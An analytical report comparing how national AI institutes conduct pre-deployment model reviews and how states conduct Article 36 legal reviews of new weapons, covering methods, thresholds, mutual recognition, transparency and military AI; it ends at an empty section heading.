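# Making national pre-deployment reviews of AI systems consistent with each other

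## What national reviews of AI models are, and what it means for them to be consistent

In a pre-deployment review, a public body examines an AI model or system before the developer releases it, whether or not that body can block the release. National institutes are public bodies that test advanced models. They include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU AI Office also counts, although it serves a union of states. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

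Each institute uses its own methods, often to review the same few models. Whether their findings are consistent depends on what the reviews involve.

### The steps of a review

A review begins when the developer gives the institute access to the model, and what the institute can learn depends on the kind of access. The public version of a model normally refuses dangerous requests, so an institute that tests only that version learns how well the refusals hold but little about what the model could do without them. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year's practice, the institute asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, one not trained to refuse, as well as the public version. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards off, train the model further on chosen tasks, and talk regularly with the engineers who knew it best. NIST reports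 that developers also frequently supply CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

The institute then chooses its tests. AISI focused at first on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on people and society, models acting autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. For each of these, it could run automated question sets, give the model long tasks to do as an agent, ask experts to probe it by hand (red teaming), or measure whether people do a task better with the model than with an internet search. Time limits the choice. AISI's pilot scheme started with automated tests that took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results led to one to two weeks of partly manual testing, and serious ones to several weeks of further work. The scheme relies on the quick tests catching whatever the slower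 ones would have caught, and AISI called how well they do this an open scientific question.

Elicitation is the work testers do on prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. They might reword a question, or build software around the model that lets it browse the web and manage files. If they do too little of this, the model looks less capable than it would be with a determined user. If they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later report, the score comes out too high, so AISI used separate tasks for tuning and reporting.

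Scoring turns the outputs into numbers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. Open answers need a rubric, which lists what a full or partial answer must contain. A second language model often applies the rubric, and AISI calibrated these automatic graders against marks from human experts. Some cyber tasks avoid the need for a rubric by hiding a "flag" in a target computer system, which the model either finds or fails to find.

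A score of 62% has to be interpreted before it can inform a judgment about safety. AISI compared models with human performance and with other models, and it planned to define capability thresholds, which are abilities that indicate severe risk and should trigger some action. Choosing a threshold requires attention to the test conditions and a risk model, which is an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled and warned that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged, as in public use. The results are a much better guide to what someone could do after getting past the safeguards than to what an ordinary customer can do with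 the product.

Finally, the institute reports its findings, usually to the developer first, since the developer can still repair a safeguard before launch. In the United States, evaluators from across government also exchange feedback through a taskforce that CAISI convenes. The public may get a summary.

### Why it matters whether reviews agree

Developers release the same model in many countries, and more than one government may want to examine it first. Two governments' claims conflicted in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The administration reportedly dropped the request in October (The Straits Times,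 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and noted that AISI has no legal power to compel access. Had a developer launched a model in Britain during those days, the British government would have had to rely on the developer's own tests and whatever the US government chose to share, so it would have mattered in practice how far the American review covered Britain's concerns.

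Repeated reviews also take up developers' time and staff. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that evaluations that varied little between regions would lower costs for firms working across borders, even if some countries made them mandatory and others left them voluntary. This is plausible, though the commentary gives no figures for the current cost of repeated testing.

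The safety argument concerns rigor, meaning how much evidence a review demands, how far the reviewers check that evidence themselves, and how independent they are. A developer can tell customers and regulators abroad that a national institute examined its model and found no concern. Few of them will know how thorough the review was, so a lax one may reassure them as much as a demanding one. People may also draw stronger conclusions from a demanding review than it supports. AISI judged in its first year that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

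Some repetition across national reviews is worthwhile. AISI saw great value in several parties working on the same problem from different angles, and an alarming result is easier to believe when two teams reach it separately. Differences between reviews can also be justified. For example, safeguards may work less well in one language than in another, so a Korean and a British review could reach different findings about the same product and both be right. Reviews can therefore be consistent in a useful sense without being the same, as long as any difference between them has a reason that others can find and assess.

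### The Network

The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany were potential members at that stage, but Kenya took the last place in September, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The founders launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has a comparable institute but is not a member. Members do not necessarily review models before release.

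In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to build common testing practices, perhaps through joint tests and sharing domestic results. It also planned shared approaches to interpreting tests. It qualified nearly every commitment with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A little over a year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members confirmed the present name, which replaces "safety" with "measurement". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced on 9 December 2025 that the UK had become coordinator.

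The Network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026. It covers automated tests of models, from choosing benchmarks to keeping logs, but leaves out red teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and the interpretation of results. This guidance therefore begins to carry out the founding plan for common testing practice, but not the plan for common interpretation. The Network will address agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

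### Four things that can agree or differ

Two reviews of the same model can agree or differ in their methods, measured results, criteria and final judgements. People who call for "consistent" reviews often don't say which of these they mean.

Method covers access, the choice of tests, elicitation and scoring. The goal here is comparability, which means that a difference between two test results can be attributed to the models and not to the methods. Comparability does not always require identical procedures. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to score outputs by the same criteria, but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should use prompts that suit that model, because a prompt that works badly on it shows little about its limits. Shared software leaves these choices open. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that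 several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing framework. Each user still has to choose tasks and prompts.

The measured result is the model's score. Criteria are the risks or rules that a review considers and the level at which a finding counts against release. The final judgement is what the institute concludes, and it need not follow automatically from the score. Two institutes with the same score and the same limit may reach different judgements because only one trusts the safeguards on the public version.

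An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Three institutes test one model for the same dangerous capability.

| Institute | Score | Concerned above | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | Raises a concern |
| B | 58% | 60% | Clears the model |
| C | 62% | 70% | Clears the model |

B and C reach the same judgement for unrelated reasons. B uses the same limit as A but measured a lower score, so any fix has to start with the measurement. The gap between the two scores might be due to chance. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). With 100 separately chosen tasks at each institute, the difference between A's score and B's has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. With 2,500 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points, and the gap probably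 reflects something the two institutes did differently. Perhaps B's staff spent less time on prompts. B could also get A's answer by lowering its limit to 57%, but that would only hide the measurement problem, and the next model might need a different correction.

C measured exactly what A measured, so better tests or common prompts would not change its verdict. The two disagree about how much of the dangerous ability is too much. C's officials may believe that an attacker would need more help than a model scoring 62% can give. To settle that, A and C would have to compare their risk models, and they might then find that their governments tolerate different levels of risk. The institutes still have work to do on thresholds and risk models. AISI wrote early on that evaluators and companies needed a shared standard for thresholds. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*,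 published in February 2026, records agreement among Network members on clear objectives and repeatable methods, but lists as an open question whether evaluations should use risk models at all.

Matching verdicts can also mislead, by hiding disagreement. Suppose institute D scores the model at 72% against a limit of 70%. It raises a concern, as A does, but its measurement and its limit both differ from A's.

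An outsider who hears only that B and C found no cause for concern cannot tell the two cases apart. Whether outsiders can do so depends on transparency, meaning how much of a review's method, evidence and outcome the institute discloses, and to whom. The Canadian AI Safety Institute observes in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), that evaluators' disclosure practices differ with their roles and interests. Full disclosure has risks, since a published set of dangerous questions may help an attacker and can leak into the training of the next model. In the example, though, publishing the score and the limit would be enough to distinguish B's case from C's without revealing any test questions.

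### Harmonization, mutual recognition and peer review

Governments can make such reviews more consistent in several ways. One is harmonization, which means making the reviews alike in method, criteria or both. Common methods would probably move B towards A without affecting C, whereas a common limit would probably move C towards A without affecting B. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an ambitious version, in which an International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, would harmonize and monitor domestic regimes, and countries without a certified regime would lose access to advanced chips. Regulators under those regimes could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a model may be released. The Network has published nothing nearly as ambitious.

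Mutual recognition is an agreement under which one body accepts another's data, results or conclusions in place of its own, while their reviews remain different. Which of these it accepts can change the outcome. If A accepts C's score of 62% and applies its own limit of 60%, it raises a concern, just as it would have after its own test. If A accepts C's conclusion, it also accepts C's limit. With B, even accepting the score is risky, because 58% passes under A's limit but may be too low if B's elicitation was weak. A could guard against this by asking for B's raw outputs and records of its prompts, so that its staff could see how hard B had tried.

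Peer review here means that counterparts from other countries examine a national body's procedures and work. They need not test the model again. Reviewers from A might well notice that B had allowed two days for elicitation where they would have allowed ten. At C they would find sound measurements but a limit they disliked. They could ask C to explain publicly why it chose 70%, but C's government would still decide whether to change it.

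## Article 36 weapons reviews: one legal duty, many national procedures

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires each state that joins to examine every new weapon, means or method of warfare and decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol prescribes no procedure for these Article 36 reviews, so governments have designed their own and conducted the reviews separately. Almost fifty years of these reviews provide a record of what happens when countries agree that they must review something but don't agree on how to do it.

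### The wording of the duty

The article is a single sentence, and its drafters did not define the main terms. Lawyers have had to work out its meaning phrase by phrase.

The duty applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, from early research to entry into service. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, advises in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) that a state making a weapon should review it at the design stage, again as the technology develops, and in any case before signing a production contract. It advises a state buying a weapon to review it before signing the purchase agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that reviewers can examine an idea under study less intensively than a finished product.

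The review covers any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". Buchan writes that lawyers widely understand a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, and an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Means of warfare are other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is an established way of using either, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than a commander's tactics on a single day. "New" means new to the state concerned. The ICRC includes an old design that a state is buying for the first time, a weapon with an altered function, and an unchanged weapon if the state that owns it joins a treaty that may affect it.

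Each state party must "determine" whether the law would prohibit the weapon's "employment". The ICRC takes "employment" to mean normal or expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. The prohibition may apply "in some or all circumstances", so a review can find a weapon unlawful in only some situations. Poison is always unlawful, but a shell with a very wide blast may be lawful in open country and unlawful in a town. Reviewers can approve such a shell on conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and how they may use force.

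Finally, reviewers must apply the protocol and "any other rule of international law applicable" to their own state. States have joined different treaties, so different rules can apply to the same weapon. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that New Zealand's reviewers apply the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter smaller explosives. At the time, the US Defense Department regarded them as legitimate weapons. (The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.) Some of the variation between national reviews therefore comes from the duty itself, and better procedures would not remove it.

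### What the article leaves open

Article 36 does not specify who conducts a review, what procedure and evidence they use, or what effect the review has. Jevglevskaja (2021) concludes in *Interpretation of Article 36* that the article permits variation in form and procedure. In her reading, a state need not keep a permanent review body, but a state that regularly develops or buys weapons must have some coherent internal approach. The ICRC infers that every party needs a formal procedure and a standing mechanism. The two positions differ mainly over states that seldom acquire weapons.

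Commentators disagree more sharply about who may conduct a review. Buchan would accept a standing committee, a temporary one, a single official or even a battlefield commander, provided the reviewer has enough legal expertise. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, concluded from the negotiating history that the task belongs to national government. *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, quotes Parks and proposes a compromise for weapons that soldiers alter at the front. Legal advisers in the field would decide whether an alteration needs a new review, and national authorities would carry out any review.

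States have advice, but no binding standard, on what evidence a weapons review should consider. The ICRC suggests that reviewers look at a weapon's accuracy and failure rate, the area it affects, the wounds and deaths it is likely to cause, and how long any environmental damage would last. It also recommends that reviewers have the power to order tests. A state that asked only for the manufacturer's brochure would ignore this advice, but it would be hard to show that it had breached the text of Article 36.

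The legal effect of a review is also uncertain, because Article 36 requires a state to "determine" whether a weapon's use would be prohibited but does not specify what must follow. The ICRC found it difficult to see how a state could justify buying a weapon without a favourable finding. A later ICRC factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, states more firmly that the state must give effect to the finding, whether that means approval, a halt, a modification or a restriction on use. This is convincing for a weapon that is unlawful in every use, because the state could never lawfully fire it, whatever the formal status of its reviewers' opinion. It settles less when a weapon is unlawful only in some situations, because the state must then turn the finding into orders and training, and the protocol contains no instructions for doing so.

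### How many states comply, and whether custom binds the rest

Few parties are known to carry out the duty. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja counted 174 parties to the protocol and identified at least twenty states with review processes. Those twenty include the United States and Israel, which are not parties, so she identified a process in only about one party in ten. Several of the twenty had merely declared at international meetings that they complied.

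Jevglevskaja notes that at a 2016 meeting on autonomous weapons, some delegations argued that national reviews had limited value without common international standards. A review can still stop a state from buying an unlawful weapon even if other countries review weapons differently. But the objection is stronger when one government wants reassurance from another's review.

States outside the protocol would also have to review their weapons if the duty had become customary international law. A customary rule exists only if states follow a widespread, consistent practice because they believe the law requires it. Jevglevskaja's *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* (2021), another chapter of the book, argues that Article 36 fails this test. States would have to review weapons at the earliest stage of acquisition out of legal obligation, and their practice would have to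 be "extensive and virtually uniform". The chapter also rejects a narrower customary duty, supported by some commentators, to review weapons just before forces start to use them.

Buchan sets out the case that customary law also requires weapons reviews, and finds it difficult to make. Almost every state has joined the protocol, so few non-parties remain to show what governments would do without it. International courts have sometimes dealt with this problem by treating very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, and an 1868 declaration signed in St Petersburg already contained a duty to review. But many parties seem to neglect Article 36, and the positions of the two non-parties known to conduct reviews do not support the case. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States told SIPRI that it considers reviews a best practice that custom does not require. Israel has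 called reviews the best way to ensure that it uses lawful means of warfare, without describing them as an obligation.

Another possible source of a wider duty is the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. This obligation is also customary. Buchan argues that a state cannot meet it without reviewing weapons before fielding them, and the ICRC likewise derives a duty to review from it. This argument does not depend on how many states conduct reviews, but it reads a specific procedure into a very general promise. Even if it succeeds, the resulting duty is narrower than Article 36 because it covers only the stage before use and only the law of armed conflict. Jevglevskaja's case against a customary Article 36 looks strong given the known state practice. If she is right, states outside the protocol can decide whether to review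 weapons and against which rules.

### Nine procedures in 2017

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) produced the fullest comparison. It sent a questionnaire to governments and published the results for nine states in December 2017. The table summarises what Boulanin and Verbruggen reported about each state. The governments described their own arrangements at that time, and nobody audited how well the reviewers followed them. The entries vary greatly in length, so a state may consider something its entry does not mention.

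| State | Reviewers | Effect of the finding | Criteria beyond the existing law of armed conflict | Evidence and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Six-member defence ministry commission | Advisory, usually followed | Human rights law, especially the right to life; no anticipation of future law | Manufacturer's description; own tests if necessary and possible |
| Germany | Defence ministry steering group | Binding unless overruled, but does not decide the purchase | None specified; conventional weapons only | Full technical description and environmental effects, with medical opinions if applicable; can seek further expertise |
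| Netherlands | Working group and commission, then the minister | Minister's decision binds the armed forces | Human rights law where it gives specific guidance; policy, publicity and environmental concerns | Manufacturer's data, checked at least against open sources; further tests where necessary and possible |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding, with no appeal | Other treaties; likely developments in the law of armed conflict | Open and classified information; independent tests where appropriate |
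| Norway | Armed forces, with an advisory committee for difficult cases | Committee's advice carries weight, but leaders may set it aside | Rules likely to bind Norway soon; ethics and non-binding standards | No standard described; can consult outside experts |
| Sweden | Independent delegation that the government appoints | Not legally binding; requesting agency can appeal to the government | Human rights and disarmament law | Requesting agency's documents; can ask for more |
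| Switzerland | Legal section of the defence ministry | Purchase requires confirmation that the weapon is lawful | Human rights law for possible police uses | Manufacturer's documents; own tests if necessary |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers in a defence ministry office | Formal written advice | Applicable human rights law; nuclear weapons excluded | Manufacturer's and forces' documents; independent tests possible |
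| United States | Authorized lawyers, mainly in each armed service | Legal opinion; no purchase until legal requirements are met | Domestic law and arms control agreements; human rights law usually left out | Requirements vary by service |

The reviews differ widely in their formal legal effect. A Belgian commission that finds a weapon unlawful can only advise the Chief of Defence, who heads the armed forces. In New Zealand, no weapon may enter service unless it passes the director's review. Sweden's delegation approves or refuses a project, but its decision does not bind the agency that requested it, and the agency can take the matter to the government. The differences are probably smaller in practice, since Belgian commanders usually follow the advice and Norwegian findings carry significant weight.

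The reviews would be difficult to compare by counting refusals. A low refusal rate in the Netherlands would be a poor sign of leniency, because Dutch officials warn a requesting service early if a refusal looks likely, which gives it time to withdraw the request or propose another weapon. Nearly all Dutch approvals also carry conditions or restrictions. In the United States, the reviewing lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone, but can recommend training or suitable rules of engagement.

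The criteria differ even where the governments apply similar treaties. Belgian reviewers consider human rights law, while American reviewers usually do not. When American reviewers do look at police use of a weapon, it tends to count in the weapon's favour, because they may infer from widespread use that states think the weapon compatible with human rights, and hence with the customary law of war. Adding human rights law to every review would therefore not guarantee that it affected reviewers' conclusions in the same way.

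Legal scholars also disagree about whether human rights law belongs in weapons reviews. Buchan takes "any other rule" in Article 36 to include human rights and environmental law, and the ICRC includes both "as relevant". Jevglevskaja sees little reason to include human rights law because she doubts it would add much to the protection that the law of armed conflict already gives. The wording supports Buchan's reading. Jevglevskaja's objection about usefulness may hold for an artillery shell, but it is weaker for a surveillance system, because the law of armed conflict permits armies to gather information, whereas the right to privacy may limit how they do it.

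Norway takes account of rules it expects to come into force soon, and New Zealand considers likely developments in the law of armed conflict. Belgium does neither. Considering future rules can save a government from paying for a weapon it will soon have to scrap. Buchan, who cites a 2004 British military manual as another example of this practice, regards it as a policy choice that goes beyond Article 36.

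Reviewers also differ in how they treat the Martens clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The ICRC recommends considering the clause when no other rule applies. Belgian reviewers keep it in mind, while New Zealand's do not specifically consider it. Buchan would use it to interpret other rules, not as a separate test.

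Britain and Germany both exclude nuclear weapons from their reviews. Britain entered a reservation to that effect when it ratified the protocol, and Germany declared that the protocol's new rules apply only to conventional weapons. The exclusion matters much less in practice for Germany, which has no nuclear weapons of its own.

Most of the nine countries start their reviews with documents from the manufacturer or the agency that wants the weapon, but their procedures then differ. The Dutch decide how far to trust a manufacturer's data based on the type of weapon and their past experience with the firm, but they never accept its assurance that the weapon is lawful. British and Swiss authorities can run their own tests. Sweden's delegation leaves testing to the requesting agency but can ask for more information if the results seem unscientific or hard to interpret.

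No state in the table is clearly the most rigorous. Sweden's reviewers are the most independent, since their delegation sits outside the government, but they depend on the requesting agency for test results. Germany asks for detailed documents, but its reviewers belong to the ministry that buys the weapons. The Chief of Defence chairs the Dutch commission, so the head of the forces that will use a weapon helps judge it. In Britain, a second lawyer checks each written opinion but works in the same office as the first.

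Urgency can also shorten a review. The Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain have faster review procedures for weapons that their forces need quickly. If the Belgian commission cannot meet in time, legal advisers may give an opinion without it, for instance when troops abroad need to use another state's ammunition. American policy requires a legal review even for urgent purchases and has no fast track for it.

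### Different definitions within one government

The American services do not share a definition of "weapon". Boulanin and Verbruggen quote three that were in force in 2017. The Army's, from 1979, covered conventional arms and devices intended to injure, destroy or disable enemy personnel, materiel or property. The Navy's did not specify an enemy and expressly included non-lethal weapons, but left out launch platforms such as ships and aircraft. The Air Force's included devices that temporarily incapacitate people or equipment, but left out launch platforms and training devices.

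The overlap was large, and a separate policy required all the services to review non-lethal weapons. The Air Force also required reviews of "cyber capabilities", which the Army and Navy definitions did not mention, and this difference could have mattered more. Not every country excludes launch platforms. A 2016 Danish military manual, which Buchan quotes, requires reviews of delivery systems as well as weapons.

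The services also asked for different evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's (2017) answers to SIPRI, the Navy's file had to include a list of the weapon's parts, the plan for its use, and its effects on bodies and objects. The Navy also wanted the weapon's accuracy compared with that of similar weapons that had already passed a review. The Army required a general description, the weapon's mission and the desired effect on the target, and its lawyers could ask for more. If a lawyer requested it, Air Force staff had to supply a description, the intended use and the likely effects, including any relevant tests or computer models. Lawyers applying the same law in the same department could therefore start with very different files. The department's central policy did not generally specify what information a reviewer had to consider.

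The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* replaced the 1979 regulation in September 2019. The older text limited a "weapon system" to the weapon and components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. The newer one, as the Lieber Institute quotes it, covers components that the weapon needs in order to have that effect. A targeting sensor, which injures nobody by itself, seems to fit the newer definition better. Under the new regulation, a review is also no longer valid if someone changes a weapon in service so much that it no longer matches the system the lawyers examined. The Lieber Institute cites newer Air Force and Navy rules as well, so the 2017 definitions now describe past practice.

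### One device, two lawful answers

Suppose a company offers Belgium and Norway the same truck-mounted device, which uses very loud sound to drive people out of buildings and can damage their hearing at close range. No treaty in force mentions such devices, but both governments have accepted a new convention that will ban them starting next year.

In Belgium, the head of the purchasing programme notifies the defence ministry's chief legal official, who passes the file to the review commission. The commission obtains the manufacturer's technical description and orders its own tests. It considers the right to life as well as the law of armed conflict, and concludes that troops can lawfully use the device at distances above 50 metres. It does not consider the coming ban, because Belgian reviews do not anticipate future law. Its members unanimously advise the Chief of Defence to approve the device,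 with training on the minimum distance. (The commission has recommended similar guidelines on distance for real projectiles that strike with non-lethal force.) The Chief of Defence follows the advice, and Belgium buys the device.

Norway's armed forces begin their review at the concept stage. They first look for a specific ban, then apply the general rules against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate attacks, and finally consider other restrictions. They reach the same answer as Belgium on existing law, using the same test results and the same 50 metres. But they must also consider rules that will probably bind Norway soon. Because the case is difficult, they consult the advisory committee. It recommends against the purchase, and the Chief of Defence agrees.

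Both governments have complied with Article 36, which concerns the law that applies to a state at the time of the review. As with institutes A and C in the earlier example, better testing would not resolve their disagreement, because they agree about what the device does. Much of the difference will disappear next year. Buchan argues that a state must review the affected weapons again when its legal obligations change. The Belgian device would then fail. By then, Belgium will have paid for a weapon that it could use for only a year, and Belgian troops may have used it in situations where Norwegian troops could not.

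Two states can reach different outcomes even when their reviewers agree, because their reviews differ in legal effect. If reviewers in Belgium and New Zealand both found the device unlawful under existing law, New Zealand's procedure would end the purchase, but Belgium's Chief of Defence could formally go ahead with it against the commission's advice. Belgium would still break international law if it used the device.

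### What AI adds to the disagreement

Military AI makes it harder to decide which systems need review. Systems that find and attack targets themselves are plainly weapons, but others advise people who make the final decision. Buchan discusses three advisory systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. In Buchan's view, all three are means of warfare because they directly affect the ability to attack, even though human operators choose the targets. Software for mapping terrain or steering a ship would not qualify.

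Not every state would have to review such advisory systems. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general, so its lawyers would need to ask whether the software is an integral part of a weapon. A targeting program that runs separately on an analyst's computer might therefore not receive a formal review, although Boulanin and Verbruggen report that American lawyers do advise on new methods of warfare where appropriate. Germany's definition, by contrast, includes objects that directly influence defensive as well as offensive capabilities, so it could cover a program that only warns of incoming attacks.

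Cyber tools raise a similar problem, because they may wipe data or disable a network without causing physical damage. Buchan lists France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that treat some such operations as attacks, which would make the software a weapon. Jevglevskaja warns that if states define "attack" narrowly, some cyber capabilities will fall outside the duty to review, however devastating their consequences. Governments with different definitions would then exclude different products from review while claiming to follow the same article.

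The timing of reviews is also contentious. Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including their time in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Under that test, lawyers must review software that defends a state's own networks again if programmers enable it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but they need not review a drone again if engineers make it lighter to save fuel.

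This test works well for a software update, which someone makes at a known time. It is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning after release, because its behaviour may change without anyone deciding to modify it. Somebody would have to keep testing the system for material changes, which is close to the continuous review that Buchan considers unnecessary. The ICRC recommended in 2006 that states review a weapon again when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects, including after purchase. For a learning system, monitoring results would then be a reason to reopen the review. The law may also change, since states are discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons.

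Reviewers may also disagree about how much evidence is enough. A system may distinguish soldiers from civilians very accurately in tests even though its developers cannot explain how. Buchan argues that such a system may comply with the law more by luck than by judgement, and may behave unpredictably in surroundings its training data did not cover. In Buchan's view, technical experts must satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, reviewers may have to limit the system to defensive tasks or stable environments, require direct human control, or reject it. Article 36 sets no required level of reliability, so two careful reviewers could choose different restrictions based on the same test results.

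One of Buchan's examples is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in rougher conditions. Buchan proposes that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only where it can be used lawfully. Under the Dutch procedure of 2017, the minister could make those limits binding on the armed forces, whereas an American lawyer who reached the same conclusion could generally only recommend them.

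## Secrecy in weapons reviews, and the attempts to bring them closer together

Jevglevskaja identified at least twenty countries that review their new weapons, and other estimates are similar. The most recent, from Buchan in 2026, is fewer than 20, but it relies on a 2019 article. By comparison, the protocol has more than 170 parties.

The number of states with a formal weapons review procedure has hardly changed in a decade. Boulanin (2015) wrote in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. When SIPRI released the paper, it said fewer than 20 states had a formal one. In 2016 Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, estimated that between 15 and 20 of the 174 parties conducted their own reviews.

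These figures cover only the procedures known to outsiders, and the total may have risen since 2019 without a recount. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, reports in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), that Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures and that France has issued instructions for its reviewers. The older totals may already include some of these states. The ICRC points out that Article 84 of the protocol lets parties ask one another about their procedures, but the answer would go to the government that asked, not to the public.

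### Who can read a review

Governments that do review weapons have very different rules about who may see the results. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded these arrangements in 2017:

| State | Access to review records in 2017 |
|---|---|
| United States | Classified; generally open to the office that produced them, though military lawyers often share them with colleagues in other departments |
| Belgium | Unclassified, but only for people who need to know |
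| Netherlands | Government employees who need to know |
| Germany | Case by case, under domestic law |
| Sweden | Anyone may request unclassified decisions and documents |
| New Zealand | Internal record; the public may be able to obtain information under a 1982 freedom-of-information law |

The UK Ministry of Defence (2016) gave the usual reason for secrecy in *UK Weapon Reviews*, writing that reviews inherently deal with classified material about how weapons perform and how forces use them, so national security will always limit openness.

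Outsiders could learn little about reviews even in the more open systems. New Zealand had kept an internal record of its reviews for less than a decade. Sweden's delegation completed only two or three reviews a year, and some of the documents could still be classified.

The Netherlands has since become much more open. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the secretary of the Dutch review commission, described the change in the same Lieber Institute series in March 2024. Until 2019 the defence ministry treated the commission's opinions as sensitive because they contained operational details and manufacturers' commercial data, although it was willing to share the commission's work with other governments. In 2019 the commission advised the minister to reexamine all its past opinions for possible publication, and the ministry finished doing so in 2020. Almost all the opinions are now on the government's website,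 in Dutch and with some passages removed, and the ministry adds new ones whenever it can.

Boddens Hosang also writes that officials deciding what to withhold should first check whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already disclosed it, since procurement notices and trade magazines reveal a great deal about most weapons. They can move classified details to an annex and publish the rest. The fact that an army owns a weapon is usually less sensitive than how it will use the weapon in a particular operation, and weapons reviews deal only with the first. However, other governments can limit what the Dutch publish. If a weapon falls under American export restrictions, a Dutch opinion may have to leave out information that the Netherlands would otherwise release.

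Boddens Hosang thinks the benefits of publication have far outweighed any concerns. That is an insider's view, but the archive supports it, since the ministry was able to release nearly everything the commission had written since 1978. Much of what other governments keep secret in their reviews may therefore be fairly harmless to publish, at least for weapons that manufacturers advertise, though a state that develops secret weapons of its own would have more to hide.

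### Why differences in outcome are mostly inferred

To show that two countries judge the same weapon differently, a researcher would need both reviews, including their evidence and reasoning. Few states publish any reviews, so such pairs are hard to find. Outsiders can compare procedures, as SIPRI did, but they mostly have to infer that the results differ.

Liivoja makes the usual inference that, because each state conducts its own reviews, its own interpretations of international law unavoidably affect the outcomes. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise writes that states interpret and implement the same obligations differently. Its lawyers are well placed to know, because they review weapons that other countries have already reviewed, but the ministry gives no example.

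The inference is strong when two states have joined different treaties on a particular weapon, but much weaker when only their procedures differ. New Zealand's director and Belgium's six-member commission might agree about every rifle and shell either has examined. If they disagreed, someone who saw only their verdicts could not tell whether the difference came from the law, the test data or how carefully the reviewers had worked. Institutes B and C in the earlier example presented the same difficulty.

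Governments probably know more about these disagreements than scholars do. British reviewers keep in contact with their counterparts in allied countries, and the armed services have some exchange posts abroad. The Dutch archive could help outsiders learn about the disagreements, provided they can find another country's review of the same product. It may still lack some of the most informative cases, because if a Dutch service withdraws its request after an early warning, there may be no opinion to publish.

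### The guide, the forum and the compendium

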